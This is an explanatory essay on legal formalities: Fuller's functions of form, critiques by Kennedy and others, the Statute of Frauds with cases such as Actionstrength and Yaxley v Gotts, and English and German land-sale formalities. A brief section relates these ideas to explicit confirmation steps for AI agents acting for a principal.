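# Legal Formalities and Explicit Confirmation for AI Agents

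## What legal formalities are and what they are for

A legal formality is a prescribed way of doing an act. If it is not followed, the law denies the act some or all of its effect. Common examples are witnesses for a will, a deed for a transfer of land and a signed document for certain promises. Most contracts need no formality. People outside the law tend to picture a contract as a signed document, but, as Emens (2025) observes in *Bound*, American law students soon learn that it usually need not be one. Where the law does require a formality, a promise made without it may be unenforceable even if the person who made it was sincere.

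The Restatement of Contracts, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, gives an example, reprinted in Open Casebook's *Statute of Frauds*, of two people who agree orally to marry three years later. Even if nobody doubts that they said it and meant it, the contract is unenforceable, because American statutes modelled on an English Act of 1677, the Statute of Frauds, require a signed writing for contracts that the parties are not to perform within a year. The statutes have a separate clause on contracts in consideration of marriage, but it exempts a couple's promises to each other, so on the same reading an oral agreement to marry in six months would need no writing.

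Lawyers call the manner in which someone does an act its *form* and the content of the act its *substance*. A and B had settled the substance but neglected the form. The sanction for that neglect is *nullity*, which means that the act is void or a court will not enforce it, whatever the parties intended. The English Act and many of the American statutes based on it use the milder version, providing only that "no action shall be brought" without the writing. The agreement may still exist in theory, but A cannot sue B on it.

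An objection to enforcing a promise can concern the promise's form or its substance, and it is not always obvious which. The American legal theorist Lon Fuller distinguished the two in his 1941 article "Consideration and Form". Open Casebook's *Formalism in Our Law of Contracts* reprints the relevant passage. Suppose someone promises a gift and then refuses to hand it over. One might hesitate to enforce the promise because witnesses could lie about it, or because people often promise gifts on impulse. Both objections concern how the giver made the promise, and a ceremony such as sealing a document would remove them. One might also think that gifts matter too little to the economy to justify a court's time. A ceremony would not remove that objection, because it concerns what the giver promised.

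### Fuller's three functions

Fuller approached legal form through a puzzle in the common law, the doctrine of consideration. Consideration is whatever the person who receives a promise gives, does or promises in exchange for it. Under the traditional rule, a promise made without consideration has no legal force, however sincere it was.

The exchange can be very unequal. On the day he died in 1837, John Thomas said before two witnesses that his wife Eleanor should have the house he lived in or £100, but nobody put this in writing while he lived. His executors respected the wish and signed an agreement giving her the house for life, in return for her promise to pay £1 a year towards the ground rent and keep the place in repair. Some years later the surviving executor turned her out. In *Thomas v Thomas* (1842) the judges held that her promises to pay the £1 and make repairs could support the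 agreement, though her husband's wish could not because it was only a motive. A court in Maine had remarked three years earlier that a cent or a peppercorn would do. If a token is enough, consideration begins to look like a ritual. Oliver Wendell Holmes, as a judge in Massachusetts, said in 1891 that it was "as much a form as a seal". Fuller identified three functions that such rituals serve.

The first is proof, which Fuller called the *evidentiary function*. He took the formulation from the English jurist John Austin, who wrote that a formality supplies evidence of the "existence and purport of the contract, in case of controversy". A written document does this, and so does a witness's signature or a notary's certificate. Fuller thought that even speech could do it if it was ceremonious enough. His example was the Roman *stipulatio*, in which the parties had to spell out the promise aloud,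 solemnly enough to fix its terms in their own minds and in those of any bystanders.

The parties to a contract use this evidence more than courts do. Emens cites an industry estimate that fewer than one contract in a thousand leads to a formal dispute. The rest of the time, the parties use the document to check what they agreed. Fuller had noticed this too. He criticised the German jurist Rudolf von Jhering, on whom he otherwise relied heavily, for thinking too much about the judge and too little about people doing business out of court.

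Form also makes people stop and think before they commit themselves. This is the *cautionary function*, and Fuller's example was the wax seal. Pressing a seal into hot wax took a little time and trouble, and in the popular mind it stood for legal seriousness, so a person doing it was likely to notice that something important was happening. (The textbook CALI's *Bargain or Gift?* counts four functions in Fuller's article and not three, because it lists deterrence separately from caution. Fuller ran the two together.)

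Fuller offered no measurements for this empirical claim. Emens reports an unpublished 2017 experiment by Monika Leszczyńska that tested something close to it. Signing by hand made people more cautious than clicking "OK" or typing their name, while typing a four-digit PIN made them about as cautious as signing. A single unpublished study is weak evidence, but it suggests that the caution comes from particular features of the act, not merely from an extra step, and that ink is not one of those features.

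The third function, *channeling*, gives people a recognised way to show whether they mean an act to have legal effect, and lets others recognise that intention. Fuller thought that most writers had overlooked this function. He borrowed Jhering's comparison with a coin, whose stamp saves people from having to weigh the metal and test its purity. A legal form likewise saves a judge from having to inquire whether the parties intended a legal transaction and, where the law has different forms for different transactions, which one they intended. The *stipulatio* served this function as well as providing proof, because two Romans who had gone through the ceremony could hardly believe afterwards that they had only been talking.

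Fuller also compared legal forms with language. A person who wants to communicate has to fit a vague thought into words that other people already know. Someone planning a transaction likewise starts with a loose set of aims and has to find the lease, sealed contract or conveyance that comes closest to them. Emens separates two functions that Fuller did not distinguish: form shows a court that a deal is legally binding, and it helps the parties tell each other which of the things they discussed belong to the deal. Writing requirements can serve both functions. According to the Restatement's note on these requirements, quoted in GCCCD's open textbook *Statute of Frauds*, they help create a climate in which people treat an agreement as tentative until they have signed it. The parties can then talk freely because they know that signing will end the negotiation.

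The functions overlap in practice. Fuller remarked that a device which clearly marks an act will usually also leave good evidence of it, even if nobody designed it to do so.

He also held that a formality adds little where the situation itself supplies proof, caution and clarity. When a woman buys a bicycle for cash and rides it home, handing over the money tends to make her think about the purchase, and anyone watching can tell that it is a sale rather than a loan. When a grandfather says over dinner that the house will be his granddaughter's one day, he doesn't show whether he is making a promise or expressing affection, and a week later the guests may disagree about what he said. The law has much more reason to ask for a document in his case than in hers.

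Fuller saw legal form as a means to an end, which courts may relax when its purposes are secure without it or when something else matters more. Gamage and Kedem (2006), in *Commodification and Contract Formation*, note that he favoured enforcing promises that rest on a moral obligation, such as a promise to pay for a benefit already received, although he conceded that the proof would often be weak.

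### The case against formalities

In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, Duncan Kennedy (1976) distinguishes formalities from rules against wrongdoing, such as the law against murder, which exist to reduce the wrongdoing. Formalities exist to help people arrange their own affairs, and the lawmaker is supposed not to care whether they sell a house, rent it out or keep it. Yet formalities work through what Kennedy calls "the contradiction of private intentions". If the parties don't express their wishes in the prescribed way, the judge deliberately ignores those wishes, and the parties lose their contract partly so that other people will learn to express theirs properly.

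Formalities are not always neutral either. Every formality places some burden on the people who use it, and Kennedy points out that it is often unclear whether the lawmaker wanted that burden to discourage the act itself. A rule that promises of bequests must be in writing may have been a safeguard against perjury, but it may also have been a way to keep property in the family.

A clear rule also covers some cases it shouldn't and misses some it should cover. Kennedy's illustration, which goes back to Jhering, is the age of legal capacity. If the purpose is to protect people too immature to choose freely, a line at 21 will disqualify some people who are mature and admit others who are not. Formalities likewise lead judges to refuse to enforce agreements that the parties meant to be binding, and sometimes to enforce terms that one or both of them never wanted. The one-year line in the Statute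 of Frauds, for example, allows enforcement of a six-month oral agreement but not a three-year one, however firmly the parties meant to be bound.

Kennedy presents the case for strict form fairly. In its defenders' view, people who want a judge to follow their wishes have a reason to learn the rules, unlike a thief, and will take more trouble to do so if the rules are few, simple and reliably applied. If everyone learns them, people's intentions will rarely be frustrated, and the lawmaker can accept the remaining cases because the system otherwise works. Judges who excuse careless parties weaken the incentive to learn the rules and make later parties more careless.

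This argument depends on whether people learn the rule. Dealers on a produce exchange probably will, but poor consumers probably won't, and many business people in between sensibly decide that lawyers cost more than the occasional disaster. The rule then helps whoever already knows it. In the worst case, one party knows that the contract must be in writing, knows that the other doesn't know, and keeps quiet. Judges who see enough of these cases start to make exceptions, and Kennedy thinks that a strict rule with half-acknowledged exceptions can discourage careful people more than an openly flexible standard would.

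Kennedy used only two functions in his own analysis, proof and caution, and complained in a footnote about a trend, begun by Fuller, of multiplying functions almost without limit. Joseph Perillo's *The Statute of Frauds in the Light of the Functions and Dysfunctions of Form* (1974) was part of that trend. It discusses the functions at much greater length, about 27 pages by Kennedy's reference, and also addresses the harms of form. Kennedy cites Perillo on one of those harms, that formal rules can give people with legal skill an advantage over people without it. He also cites Perillo's proposal for a revised Statute of Frauds as an example of a formality that a judge would apply as a flexible standard rather than a fixed rule.

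Emens adds five functions to the list, drawn from documents that people call contracts but never intend to take to court. One function is diagnostic. When a psychiatrist asks a patient to sign a promise not to attempt suicide, the patient's willingness or reluctance may be informative, whether or not the agreement has any later effect. Emens acknowledges that clinicians doubt whether such agreements work. Another function is expressive, because by signing, a person signals to the other party or to onlookers how serious they are.

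Later writers have also described the drawbacks of formalities. Emens retells the story of a law professor who paid strangers a $900 cash deposit on a sublet without a lease or a receipt, because a lease felt too formal and he trusted the handshake more. The strangers turned up with the keys, and insisting on paperwork might have spoiled the deal. Formal terms can also constrain people more than the law does. In research by J. J. Prescott and Evan Starr that Emens cites, many employees who learned that their noncompete clause was unenforceable said it would still affect their decision about whether to join a competitor.

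Gamage and Kedem use a game-theory model to describe a subtler drawback. Once the law offers a form that makes promises binding, a person who declines to use it may look insincere. Some people therefore use the form even though they would prefer that it did not exist, and a judge who treats their signature as a free choice misreads it. The result is theoretical, and they give no figures for how often this happens. But it casts doubt on an assumption in Fuller's coin comparison, that the stamp reliably indicates what is underneath.

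### What Fuller's scheme can answer

Gamage and Kedem also make an objection that is easier to answer, which is that the usual arguments from proof and caution would justify almost any formality. They argue that requiring the promisor to stand on his head and count backwards from twelve would induce caution as well as requiring consideration does. They are right that the functions do not single out consideration, which serves proof badly because it is easier to deny having received a dollar than to deny a written promise. But Fuller's scheme allows exactly this kind of comparison of forms by function. Leszczyńska's result is the same kind of comparison for caution. A legislator cannot use the scheme to deduce the best form from first principles, but can use it to decide what to compare, and some of those comparisons require experiments.

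The scheme has a partial reply to Kennedy's main charge. If a court nullifies a promise only because proof, caution or clarity is missing, it can ask whether the parties supplied them in some other way. If they did, the reason to nullify the promise is gone, and the law may offer a *cure*, a rule that saves an act despite defective form. Dagan and Gergen (2024), in *Autonomy and Form*, propose applying writing requirements more selectively. They would apply them strictly to consumer contracts with significant personal stakes. They would relax them for employees who have relied on an oral promise of job security, through promissory estoppel, a doctrine that can hold people to promises on which others have reasonably relied. This distinction responds to Kennedy's worry about who suffers from the rule, which Fuller's three functions alone do not address.

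The reply is only partial because every cure for a missing formality reduces certainty. A judge who asks whether the parties were careful enough without the form reopens the inquiry that the form was meant to close. Fuller's article gives no way to weigh wrongly invalidated transactions against time spent in litigation. In *From the Will Theory to the Principle of Private Autonomy*, a later study of the article, Kennedy faults it for underplaying the conflicts among the factors it identifies.

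The conflict between proof and caution is probably the most important one in practice. If a formality is quick and easy, it will produce records of many acts, but people will soon perform it without thinking. A slow and unusual formality makes people think more, but they will avoid it whenever they can, which leaves more acts unrecorded. The same requirement can therefore provide good proof and fail to make people cautious, so showing that a formality is useful for something does not show that it does what its supporters claim.

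### Principals, agents and confirmation

Fuller mostly had in mind people who make their own promises, but people often act through someone else. A *principal* is the person for whom an agent, human or software, acts. An *AI agent* is an AI system that takes actions through tools, such as buying, sending or deleting, rather than only answering. *Explicit confirmation* is a specific yes from the principal to a described action before the agent carries it out. Some AI agents must obtain one before they spend money or take an irreversible step. The description matters as much as the yes, because a general instruction to "sort out the flights" authorises a lot but does not confirm any particular ticket.

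Such a confirmation looks like a legal formality and may serve the same functions, but the resemblance does not show that it does, just as it did not show that a peppercorn made people careful. For both a witnessed will and a button that says "approve", we should ask which of the three functions the requirement serves, what evidence supports this, and how much it burdens the people who have to comply, including those who meant what they said but got the form wrong.

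## Whether the Statute of Frauds prevents fraud

In the preamble to the Statute of Frauds (1677), the English Parliament said the law was meant to stop fraudulent practices that people upheld by perjury and "subornation of perjury", which means getting someone else to lie under oath. Typically, a claimant said that the defendant had made him a promise, produced a witness who swore to have heard it, and collected on a bargain that was never made.

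### Why false claims were easy in 1677

Open Casebook's *More About Formalism* traces the problem to Slade's Case of 1602, after which a person suing on an informal promise could always choose a form of action that went to a jury. Under the older action of debt, the defendant could clear himself by swearing that he owed nothing and bringing others to swear that they believed him. This procedure, called compurgation, had favoured defendants too much, but juries of the time were arguably too favourable to claimants. They were no longer groups of neighbours who knew the parties, and judges did not yet confine them to the evidence heard in court. The Alberta Law Reform Institute, in a 1970s study of the Statute, adds that jurors could decide a case on facts they claimed to know privately, that their verdict was practically impossible to appeal, and that judges were only beginning to order new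 trials for error.

The rules about witnesses made this worse. Neither party could testify, nor could their spouses or anyone else with an interest in the result. The Alberta study quotes the Victorian judge Lord Bowen on a merchant whose name someone had forged on a bill of exchange. The merchant had to sit in silence while his acquaintances guessed, from his other writings, whether the signature was his. A defendant facing an invented oral promise was in a similar position, but with no handwriting to compare. The claimant could call a plausible liar with no visible interest in the case, and the defendant could not testify to contradict him.

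In such a court, it made sense to require a document signed by the defendant. But statutes passed between 1844 and 1854 allowed the parties to testify, and judges gained much more control over juries. A defendant today can deny the promise on oath, and his lawyer can cross-examine the person who claims to have heard it.

### What the Act required

Section 4 covered five kinds of contract:

- a promise by an executor to pay damages out of his own pocket and not out of the dead person's estate;
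- a promise to answer for another person's debt or default, which lawyers now call a guarantee;
- an agreement made in consideration of marriage;
- a contract for the sale of land or an interest in land;
- an agreement that the parties are not to perform within a year.

A separate section, usually numbered 17, dealt with sales of goods for £10 or more. Under it, a contract without a document was still good if the buyer accepted and received part of the goods, paid part of the price, or gave something "in earnest", a token that sealed the bargain. Fuller's scheme would suggest cures like these, because they supply proof in another way. For example, someone who invents a sale of forty barrels will find it hard to explain why the buyer has none of them.

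Section 4 requires a "memorandum or note" of the contract rather than a written contract, and people can write such a memorandum without meaning to. According to the Alberta study, the memorandum may come after the agreement, though traditionally it had to exist before the lawsuit began, and a letter written for another purpose will do. On the less strict view, which Canadian courts have supported, the memorandum must contain the essential terms, which always include the parties, the property and the price. Similarly, the American rule stated in *The Statute of Frauds as a Bar to an Action in Tort* (Stepaniuk, 1985) requires the writing to identify the parties, the subject matter and the essential terms with reasonable certainty. Judges have also been generous about signatures, and a name or initials anywhere on the paper can count if the person treated the paper as expressing the contract.

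This generosity leaves a defendant who writes candidly about what he agreed to worse off than one who lies about it. A letter that admits the terms but denies liability is a sufficient memorandum, while a letter that denies there was ever a contract is not.

Only "the party to be charged", meaning the person being sued, has to have signed. If a seller writes to a buyer setting out their oral agreement and the buyer never replies, only the buyer can enforce the contract.

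A contract without a memorandum is unenforceable but not void, so it can still have effects. For example, a buyer who defaults on an oral contract for land may lose the deposit. In *Morris v Baron* (1918), the parties had replaced a written contract with an oral one. The judges held that the oral contract had cancelled the written one, but that nobody could sue on the oral one. An English law reform committee complained about this result in 1937, remarking that the parties could not possibly have intended to be left with no enforceable contract.

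### Honest claimants and false ones

When a required writing is missing, the Statute of Frauds defeats claimants who did receive a promise as well as those who invented one. It has to, because a court that could reliably tell them apart would not need the rule.

Suppose 100 people sue on oral promises with nothing in writing, 10 of them are lying, and a court hearing all the evidence would believe every honest claimant and disbelieve 7 of the 10 liars. Without the Statute, 3 defendants pay on promises they never made. With the Statute, those 3 are safe, but 90 honest claimants lose. These numbers are invented, and they leave out the main point in the Statute's favour, that some honest people will get a signature because they know they need one. The argument therefore depends on how many claimants lie, how often courts believe the liars, and how many honest people learn the rule in time. The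 Victorian reforms of evidence law presumably made courts much less likely to believe liars.

*Lawrence v Anderson*, a 1936 Vermont case reprinted in Open Casebook, shows how an honest claimant can lose. A doctor answered an emergency call and found John Anderson badly injured at the roadside, with his daughter beside him. A bystander testified that the daughter told the doctor to give her father the best care he could and that she would pay whatever it cost. Anderson died a few days later. The doctor billed the estate, then the widow, and finally sued the daughter.

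The doctor lost because he had billed the estate first, which the court took to show that he regarded the father as the debtor. The daughter's spoken promise was enough if she had taken on the debt as her own, but if she had only guaranteed her father's debt, the Statute required a writing. The jury therefore never decided whether to believe the bystander. The editors suggest that the guarantee clause also has a cautionary purpose, since people often guarantee debts out of generosity. That is a fair reason for the clause in general, but few people would want a doctor to wait for a signature at the scene of an accident.

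The Statute can also protect people who make oral promises they don't intend to keep. Someone who makes such a promise to get another person to act on it has committed a tort, and the victim can ordinarily sue for the loss. Stepaniuk examined whether American courts allow this suit when the Statute would bar a claim on the contract. Early courts mostly refused. By 1985 most courts allowed it, a substantial minority still refused, and a few decided by looking at what the victim asked for. Under the last approach, a woman who spent $5,000 relying on an oral promise worth $20,000 to her could sue for the $5,000, which compensates her for being deceived, but not for the $20,000, which would indirectly enforce the contract. Stepaniuk thought this approach the most workable in states that measure fraud damages by what the victim spent, but useless in states where those damages include the lost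 bargain anyway. All three approaches involve a tradeoff between deterring people who make false promises and deterring people who falsely claim that a promise was made.

### Actionstrength

The best-known modern English case on section 4 involved a much larger sum. In May 1999 Saint-Gobain Glass hired a contractor called Inglen to build a glass factory at Eggborough in Yorkshire, and Inglen hired Actionstrength to supply the labour. Inglen paid late from the start. On 11 February 2000 it still owed Actionstrength about £197,000 on the December invoice, and Actionstrength was threatening to withdraw its workers, according to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Actionstrength Ltd v (1) International Glass Ltd in Gl En Spa* (2001).

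Actionstrength claimed that Saint-Gobain's representative then promised orally that, if the workers stayed, Saint-Gobain would ensure Actionstrength received whatever Inglen owed it, if necessary by redirecting money it owed Inglen. The workers stayed. By early March the debt had reached about £1.3 million, neither company would pay, and Actionstrength left the site. It sued both for £1,305,493. It won against Inglen by default, but Inglen went into liquidation and the judgment was worthless.

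Saint-Gobain denied making the promise. It also argued that the promise, if made, was an unwritten guarantee, and asked the court to dismiss the claim without a trial. At that stage the judge assumes that the claimant's account is true. Actionstrength replied that Saint-Gobain had taken on an obligation of its own, to redirect its payments, and had not merely guaranteed Inglen's obligation. The first judge thought this was arguable and refused to dismiss the claim, saying the answer could depend on where one put a comma in a witness's written account of the conversation. The Court of Appeal disagreed and held that the promise was in substance a guarantee. The judges therefore had to analyse the alleged words closely to apply a rule meant to spare courts from inquiring into what people said.

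Actionstrength's remaining argument was estoppel, a doctrine that can stop people from relying on a legal right after they have led someone else to believe that they would not. It argued that Saint-Gobain could not fairly plead the Statute because Actionstrength had kept its workers on site in reliance on the promise. The House of Lords, then the highest court, rejected this argument in 2003. According to the case summary *Actionstrength Limited v International Glass Engineering In Gl En SpA and others*, Actionstrength had received no assurance beyond the promise itself, and an estoppel needed something more, such as a further assurance that Saint-Gobain would honour the promise despite the lack of a written document. Almost anyone suing on an oral guarantee can show that they relied on it, so section 4 would have no effect if reliance were enough.

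The same summary quotes Lord Hoffmann as saying that the Act's purpose was "precisely to avoid the need to decide which side was telling the truth". The parties had prepared for a five-day trial with ten witnesses of fact, and the Lords' decision made it unnecessary, so no court ever determined whether Saint-Gobain made the promise. Lawyers tend to cite the case as an example of a company getting out of a promise. It may be that, or it may be an example of the Statute defeating a false claim.

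The judges were uneasy about the result. Mondaq's *But You Promised!* (2003) lists their reasons for thinking the usual case for the rule fitted these facts badly. Both sides were experienced businesses. Saint-Gobain had an obvious interest in keeping the workers on site and benefited when they stayed. Most contracts need no writing, so nobody in the building trade would expect this one to, and the people in the room may not have realised their agreement was legally a guarantee. This last point matters for the cautionary function, because a writing requirement can only make people hesitate if they know it applies to what they are doing.

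Lord Bingham described the Act as a cure for one mischief but said it had quickly produced another, in which a party acts on what it believes is a binding oral agreement and discovers too late that it is not. The Litigation Letter's *Section 4 Statute of Frauds is alive and well* reports that he questioned whether the first mischief still outweighed the second, at least in some cases, but left the question to Parliament. Lord Hoffmann, who was less troubled, thought Parliament may well have accepted such injustices to protect people from liability for spoken words that were ill considered, ambiguous or wholly invented.

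### The English and Canadian retreat

Parliament had already repealed most of the Statute by then, and judges had narrowed it long before that. For example, they applied the one-year clause only to agreements that could not possibly be performed within a year. Under the Restatement commentary reprinted in Open Casebook, neither the parties' expectations nor the actual course of events matters. An oral agreement to build a house is therefore outside the clause if the builder could conceivably finish within a year, even if everyone expects the work to take two. The commentary describes the clause as poorly drafted for its purpose, which was reportedly to avoid relying on witnesses' memories for more than a year. Under the doctrine of part performance, judges also enforced oral land contracts when one party had acted on them in a way that indicated the contract existed.

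Commentators usually justify such exceptions by saying that they stop a wrongdoer from using the Statute as a defense, or that the other evidence is at least as reliable as a writing. Braunstein (1989), in *Remedy, Reason, and the Statute of Frauds*, argues that neither justification explains what American courts do. If he is right, the American Statute is close to what Kennedy warned about, a strict rule with half-acknowledged exceptions.

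The English reforms came in stages. In 1925 Parliament moved the rule on land contracts into a new property statute. In 1937 the Law Revision Committee, which had complained about *Morris v Baron*, recommended repealing section 4, arguing that it was a product of conditions that had long passed away. A second committee advised in 1953 that the rule be kept for guarantees. The Law Reform (Enforcement of Contracts) Act 1954 followed that advice and repealed the clauses on executors, marriage and agreements lasting over a year, together with the separate rule on sales of goods. The Act also applied to promises made before it came into force, so some people who had been unable to sue on an oral agreement now could.

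Canada moved more slowly. The Manitoba Law Reform Commission's *Report on the Statute of Frauds* (1980) describes an extreme case of a rule that people could not learn. The Statute had applied in Manitoba since 1870, when the new province adopted English law, but the provincial legislature never enacted it, so it did not appear in the province's statute books. Only the judges' use of it showed that it was in force. The Commission observed that everyone is presumed to know the law, yet a merchant could not discover this important commercial statute without an intimate knowledge of legal history. It also found that the circumstances that led to the Act no longer existed or no longer mattered. It recommended repealing the Statute and putting the parts worth keeping, suitably amended, into one new provincial law. Manitoba later repealed the Statute.

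### The American survival

Nearly every American state still has a version of the Statute. Open Casebook attributes this partly to a belief that the Statute encourages reflection as well as providing proof, and partly to changes in business. The second argument comes from the legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who wrote in 1931 that the Statute suited his own time better than the time when it was enacted. More people could read and write, and large firms already needed written records to inform their officers and coordinate their departments. The rule disappointed fewer people because they were mostly putting their agreements in writing already.

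Arthur Corbin, a leading authority on American contract law, studied the cases and reached the opposite conclusion in 1950. He thought courts had become so much better at detecting perjury that they no longer needed the Statute for that purpose. He also thought that people relied on the spoken word in more and more transactions, and that strict enforcement encouraged dishonest people to back out of real agreements. Llewellyn and Corbin may both have been right, but about different people, since a corporation with a purchasing department loses little under the Statute while a subcontractor's site manager can lose a great deal.

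Section 2-201 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute that the states enact, requires a writing for contracts to sell goods for $500 or more. It is looser than the 1677 rule. The writing must indicate that the parties made a contract, but it may omit or misstate terms, except that a court will not enforce the contract beyond the quantity of goods shown. Payment or delivery can replace the writing for the goods paid for or delivered, and an admission in court can also replace it. Before the admission exception, defendants could admit the contract and still plead the Statute, which Barnes (2020) considers hard to justify. He reports that American courts mostly continued to allow this outside sales of goods.

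The most inventive part of section 2-201 deals with confirmations between merchants. Suppose that a grain dealer and a mill agree by telephone on a thousand tonnes of wheat, and the dealer posts a signed confirmation. Under the old rule, the mill could enforce the contract against the dealer, who had signed, but the dealer could not enforce it against the mill, which had not. By staying silent, the mill got a free option, since it could hold the dealer to the contract if the price of wheat rose, or plead the Statute and buy elsewhere if the price fell. Under the Code, a confirmation that would bind its sender also satisfies the writing requirement against the merchant who receives it, if it arrives within a reasonable time, the recipient has reason to know its contents, and the recipient does not object in writing within ten days.

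The mill's silence therefore satisfies the Statute of Frauds as a signature would, but the dealer must still persuade the court that the telephone agreement took place. The rule suits merchants because they can be expected to read their post. However, a dishonest dealer can send a confirmation of a deal that never happened and hope that the mill files it unread.

Many international sales contracts don't have to be in writing. Article 11 of the 1980 UN sales convention lets parties make a contract without a document and prove it by any means, including witnesses. Countries can opt out of that article, but the United States joined the convention without doing so. An American company may therefore be able to enforce an oral sale to a foreign buyer when it could not enforce the same sale to a buyer in the next state.

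### How much fraud the Statute prevents

Writers have argued about the Statute for centuries with very little data. The English judge James Fitzjames Stephen thought that most people making contracts were no more aware of it than of air pressure. If so, it can hardly change how they make agreements. Johnston (1996), in *The Statute of Frauds and business norms*, tried to make such claims testable. He wanted to explain why experienced traders who know the law well would make a large sale without putting it in writing.

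Johnston's explanation is that the parties have other ways of enforcing their agreement. A supplier who cheats a regular customer loses that customer's future orders, with or without a document. Parties who rely on this threat will often not bother to put the agreement in writing, while those who expect to need a court will. Johnston's model, which draws on the theory of repeated games, predicts that strangers will use writing more than repeat players, who have dealt with each other before. This division is rough because losing future business deters cheating only if that business is worth more than the gain from cheating. Two companies with a long history may therefore still want a signed contract for an unusually large order.

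Johnston tested the model on reported decisions, though he knew their limitations. Most disputes settle, so those that end in a published judgment are unusual, especially under the Statute. A claimant with a proper signed contract has no need to argue about the Statute, and lawyers often advise a claimant with no writing and no plausible exception not to sue. The remaining cases are awkward ones, involving an ambiguous letter or a half-delivered order, and anyone who reads only those will conclude that judges are always straining to avoid the rule. Johnston says that a majority of the commission studying this part of the Code supported abolishing section 2-201 largely because of that impression. Even if the impression is accurate for reported cases, it may not hold for other disputes.

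Reported decisions also cannot show how often the Statute deters perjured claims, which is its main intended benefit, or how often it deters honest creditors, because people who give up their claims for lack of a signed document do not appear in the law reports.

Surveys avoid this problem but have others. The *Yale Law Journal* surveyed manufacturers about the Statute in 1957, and Stewart Macaulay later published a study of how businesses use contracts. Johnston credits such surveys with at least trying to find out what people do, but complains that they ask open-ended questions about practices and legal knowledge without a theory of when the law should matter. In construction surveys, for example, researchers asked builders how they bid for jobs but never how often they bid. Even a well-designed survey of manufacturers would show whether they write their contracts down, but not how many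 people would have lied about an oral one.

None of the arguments described here for keeping or repealing the Statute relies on a count of false claims before and after a change in the law. The Statute must stop some false claims, since a claim with no writing and no exception fails whether or not it is true. The number is unknown, but the reforms of evidence and jury trial give good reason to think it is much smaller than it was in 1677. The English Act of 1954 freed oral sales of goods from the rule but left oral guarantees subject to it, so a researcher could have compared lawsuits over the two to estimate the rule's effect. That comparison would have measured fraud only indirectly, because the court record looks the same when a perjurer wins as when an honest claimant does.

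## How land, gift and marriage law scale form to the stakes

English law freed most contracts from the Statute of Frauds in 1954, but in 1989 it became stricter about land. Until then, an oral contract to sell a house was unenforceable rather than void, and a signed memorandum written afterwards could make it enforceable. Estates Gazette's *Contracts for the sale of land* contrasts that rule with section 2 of the *Law of Property (Miscellaneous Provisions) Act 1989*, which requires the contract itself to be made in writing. A handshake between buyer and seller now creates no contract, so a later letter recording their deal cannot make it enforceable.

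The law requires more form for land partly because land is expensive and more is at stake. But monetary value doesn't explain why a promise to give someone £100 needs a deed while handing over a diamond ring needs no formality, or why a wedding needs more ceremony than a sale of shares worth millions.

### Two ways to sell a house

An English house sale has three steps. First, the parties put every term they have expressly agreed into one document, either by setting the terms out or by referring to another document that contains them, and both sign. Usually each side signs its own copy and the solicitors exchange the copies, often by telephone under a procedure of the Law Society, the solicitors' professional body. LexisNexis' *Residential contracts* explains that the exchange lets the parties control when the contract takes effect, which would otherwise be as soon as the last party signed.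 Next, the seller transfers the house by deed, a document that makes clear it is a deed and that the seller signs in front of a witness, who also signs. Finally, the buyer registers as the new owner.

According to Estates Gazette, section 2 was meant to stop people from making binding commitments inadvertently, but its rule that the document must contain all the terms created a new way for contracts to fail. If a seller promises orally to mend the roof before the buyer moves in, and nobody adds this to the document, the contract may be void. If house prices fall, the buyer can then use the missing clause to escape. Judges have limited this problem, for instance by suggesting in *Tootal Clothing v Guinea Properties* (1992) that section 2 applies only to contracts that the parties have not yet completed.

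Under section 311b of the *German Civil Code* (2002), any contract to buy or sell land must be recorded by a notary, a neutral lawyer who holds a public office. The German government's guide *Conditions and procedure for the acquisition of real estate* explains that this rule is meant to protect people from hasty contracts and make sure they are properly informed. A consumer normally receives the draft two weeks in advance, and Cross Channel Lawyers' *Template German House Sale Agreement* includes a statement in which the buyer confirms this. The notary checks the Land Register and reads the contract aloud to the parties. Under section 925 of the Code, reprinted in *Title 2. Acquisition and loss of ownership of plots of land*, the parties must also declare the transfer itself before a notary. Ownership passes only when the Land Register shows the change.

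Both the English and German systems produce good proof. The German one probably does more to make people careful, because a legally trained notary with no stake in the sale has to take them through the contract. The parties pay the notary a fee that rises with the price. An English buyer can sign without advice, although most hire a solicitor. A house in Leeds can cost the same as one in Leipzig, so we can't tell from a house's value which form the law will require.

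### Relying on an informal land deal

Keith Yaxley, a builder, agreed with Brownie Gotts to refurbish and manage a three-storey building in Cromer, Norfolk, at his own expense in return for the ground floor. Gotts's son Alan bought the building in 1991 for £65,000. The case summary *Yaxley v Gotts & Anor* reports that Yaxley asked for something in writing. Brownie Gotts promised it but never produced it, and Yaxley didn't insist because he trusted him. Three years after the flats were finished, Alan Gotts shut Yaxley out.

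Yaxley had no contract under section 2. The lawyers on both sides overlooked this at trial, which the appeal judgment (vLex, *Yaxley v Gotts and another*) calls "a remarkable feature of the case". The trial judge found that the son knew about his father's agreement and had adopted it, and awarded Yaxley a rent-free 99-year lease of the ground floor. The Gottses raised section 2 on appeal and lost. According to The Independent's *Tuesday Law Report* (1999), the agreement was void, but Yaxley was still entitled to his remedy.

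Yaxley succeeded through two overlapping doctrines. *Proprietary estoppel* can help someone whom an owner has led to expect a right in land, if that person has relied on the expectation to their detriment and it would be unconscionable for the owner to go back on it. Under a *constructive trust*, the law treats the owner as holding property for someone else's benefit because of the owner's conduct. Section 2(5) of the 1989 Act expressly leaves constructive trusts unaffected, and the judges thought that the two doctrines led to the same result in his case. Section 4 of the Statute of Frauds has no such exception, which helps to explain why reliance helped Yaxley but not the labour supplier in *Actionstrength*.

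Like other cures for missing formalities, this one required the trial judge to work out what people had said. He heard everyone's account, believed Yaxley and rejected much of what the Gottses said.

*Cobbe v Yeoman's Row* involved larger sums and a more sophisticated claimant. A company orally agreed to sell a block of flats to Cobbe, an experienced property developer, for £12 million plus a share of later profits if he obtained planning permission. He spent over £100,000 and obtained it. The company then demanded £20 million, according to the case summary *Yeoman's Row Management Ltd and Another v Cobbe*. The Court of Appeal upheld an award of half the value that the planning permission added.

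The House of Lords reversed that decision in 2008. Building Law Monthly's *The Limits of Proprietary Estoppel* explains that Cobbe received no interest in the land and could recover only the reasonable value of his services. The House of Lords' *Cobbe v Yeoman's Row Management Ltd and another* (2008) records that the company's director had encouraged him to believe the company would honour the deal. But Cobbe knew that he had no enforceable agreement. According to Landmark Chambers' *Yeomans Row Management Ltd v Cobbe* (2008), Lord Scott held that the company's unconscionable withdrawal was not enough by itself.

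Lord Walker sat in both cases. The summary *Oral Agreement Creating Proprietory Estoppel* quotes him as saying in the first that estoppel might modify section 2 and sometimes perhaps even counteract it. The Law Gazette reports his warning in *Cobbe* that estoppel was not "a joker or wild card" for a court that disapproves of someone's conduct.

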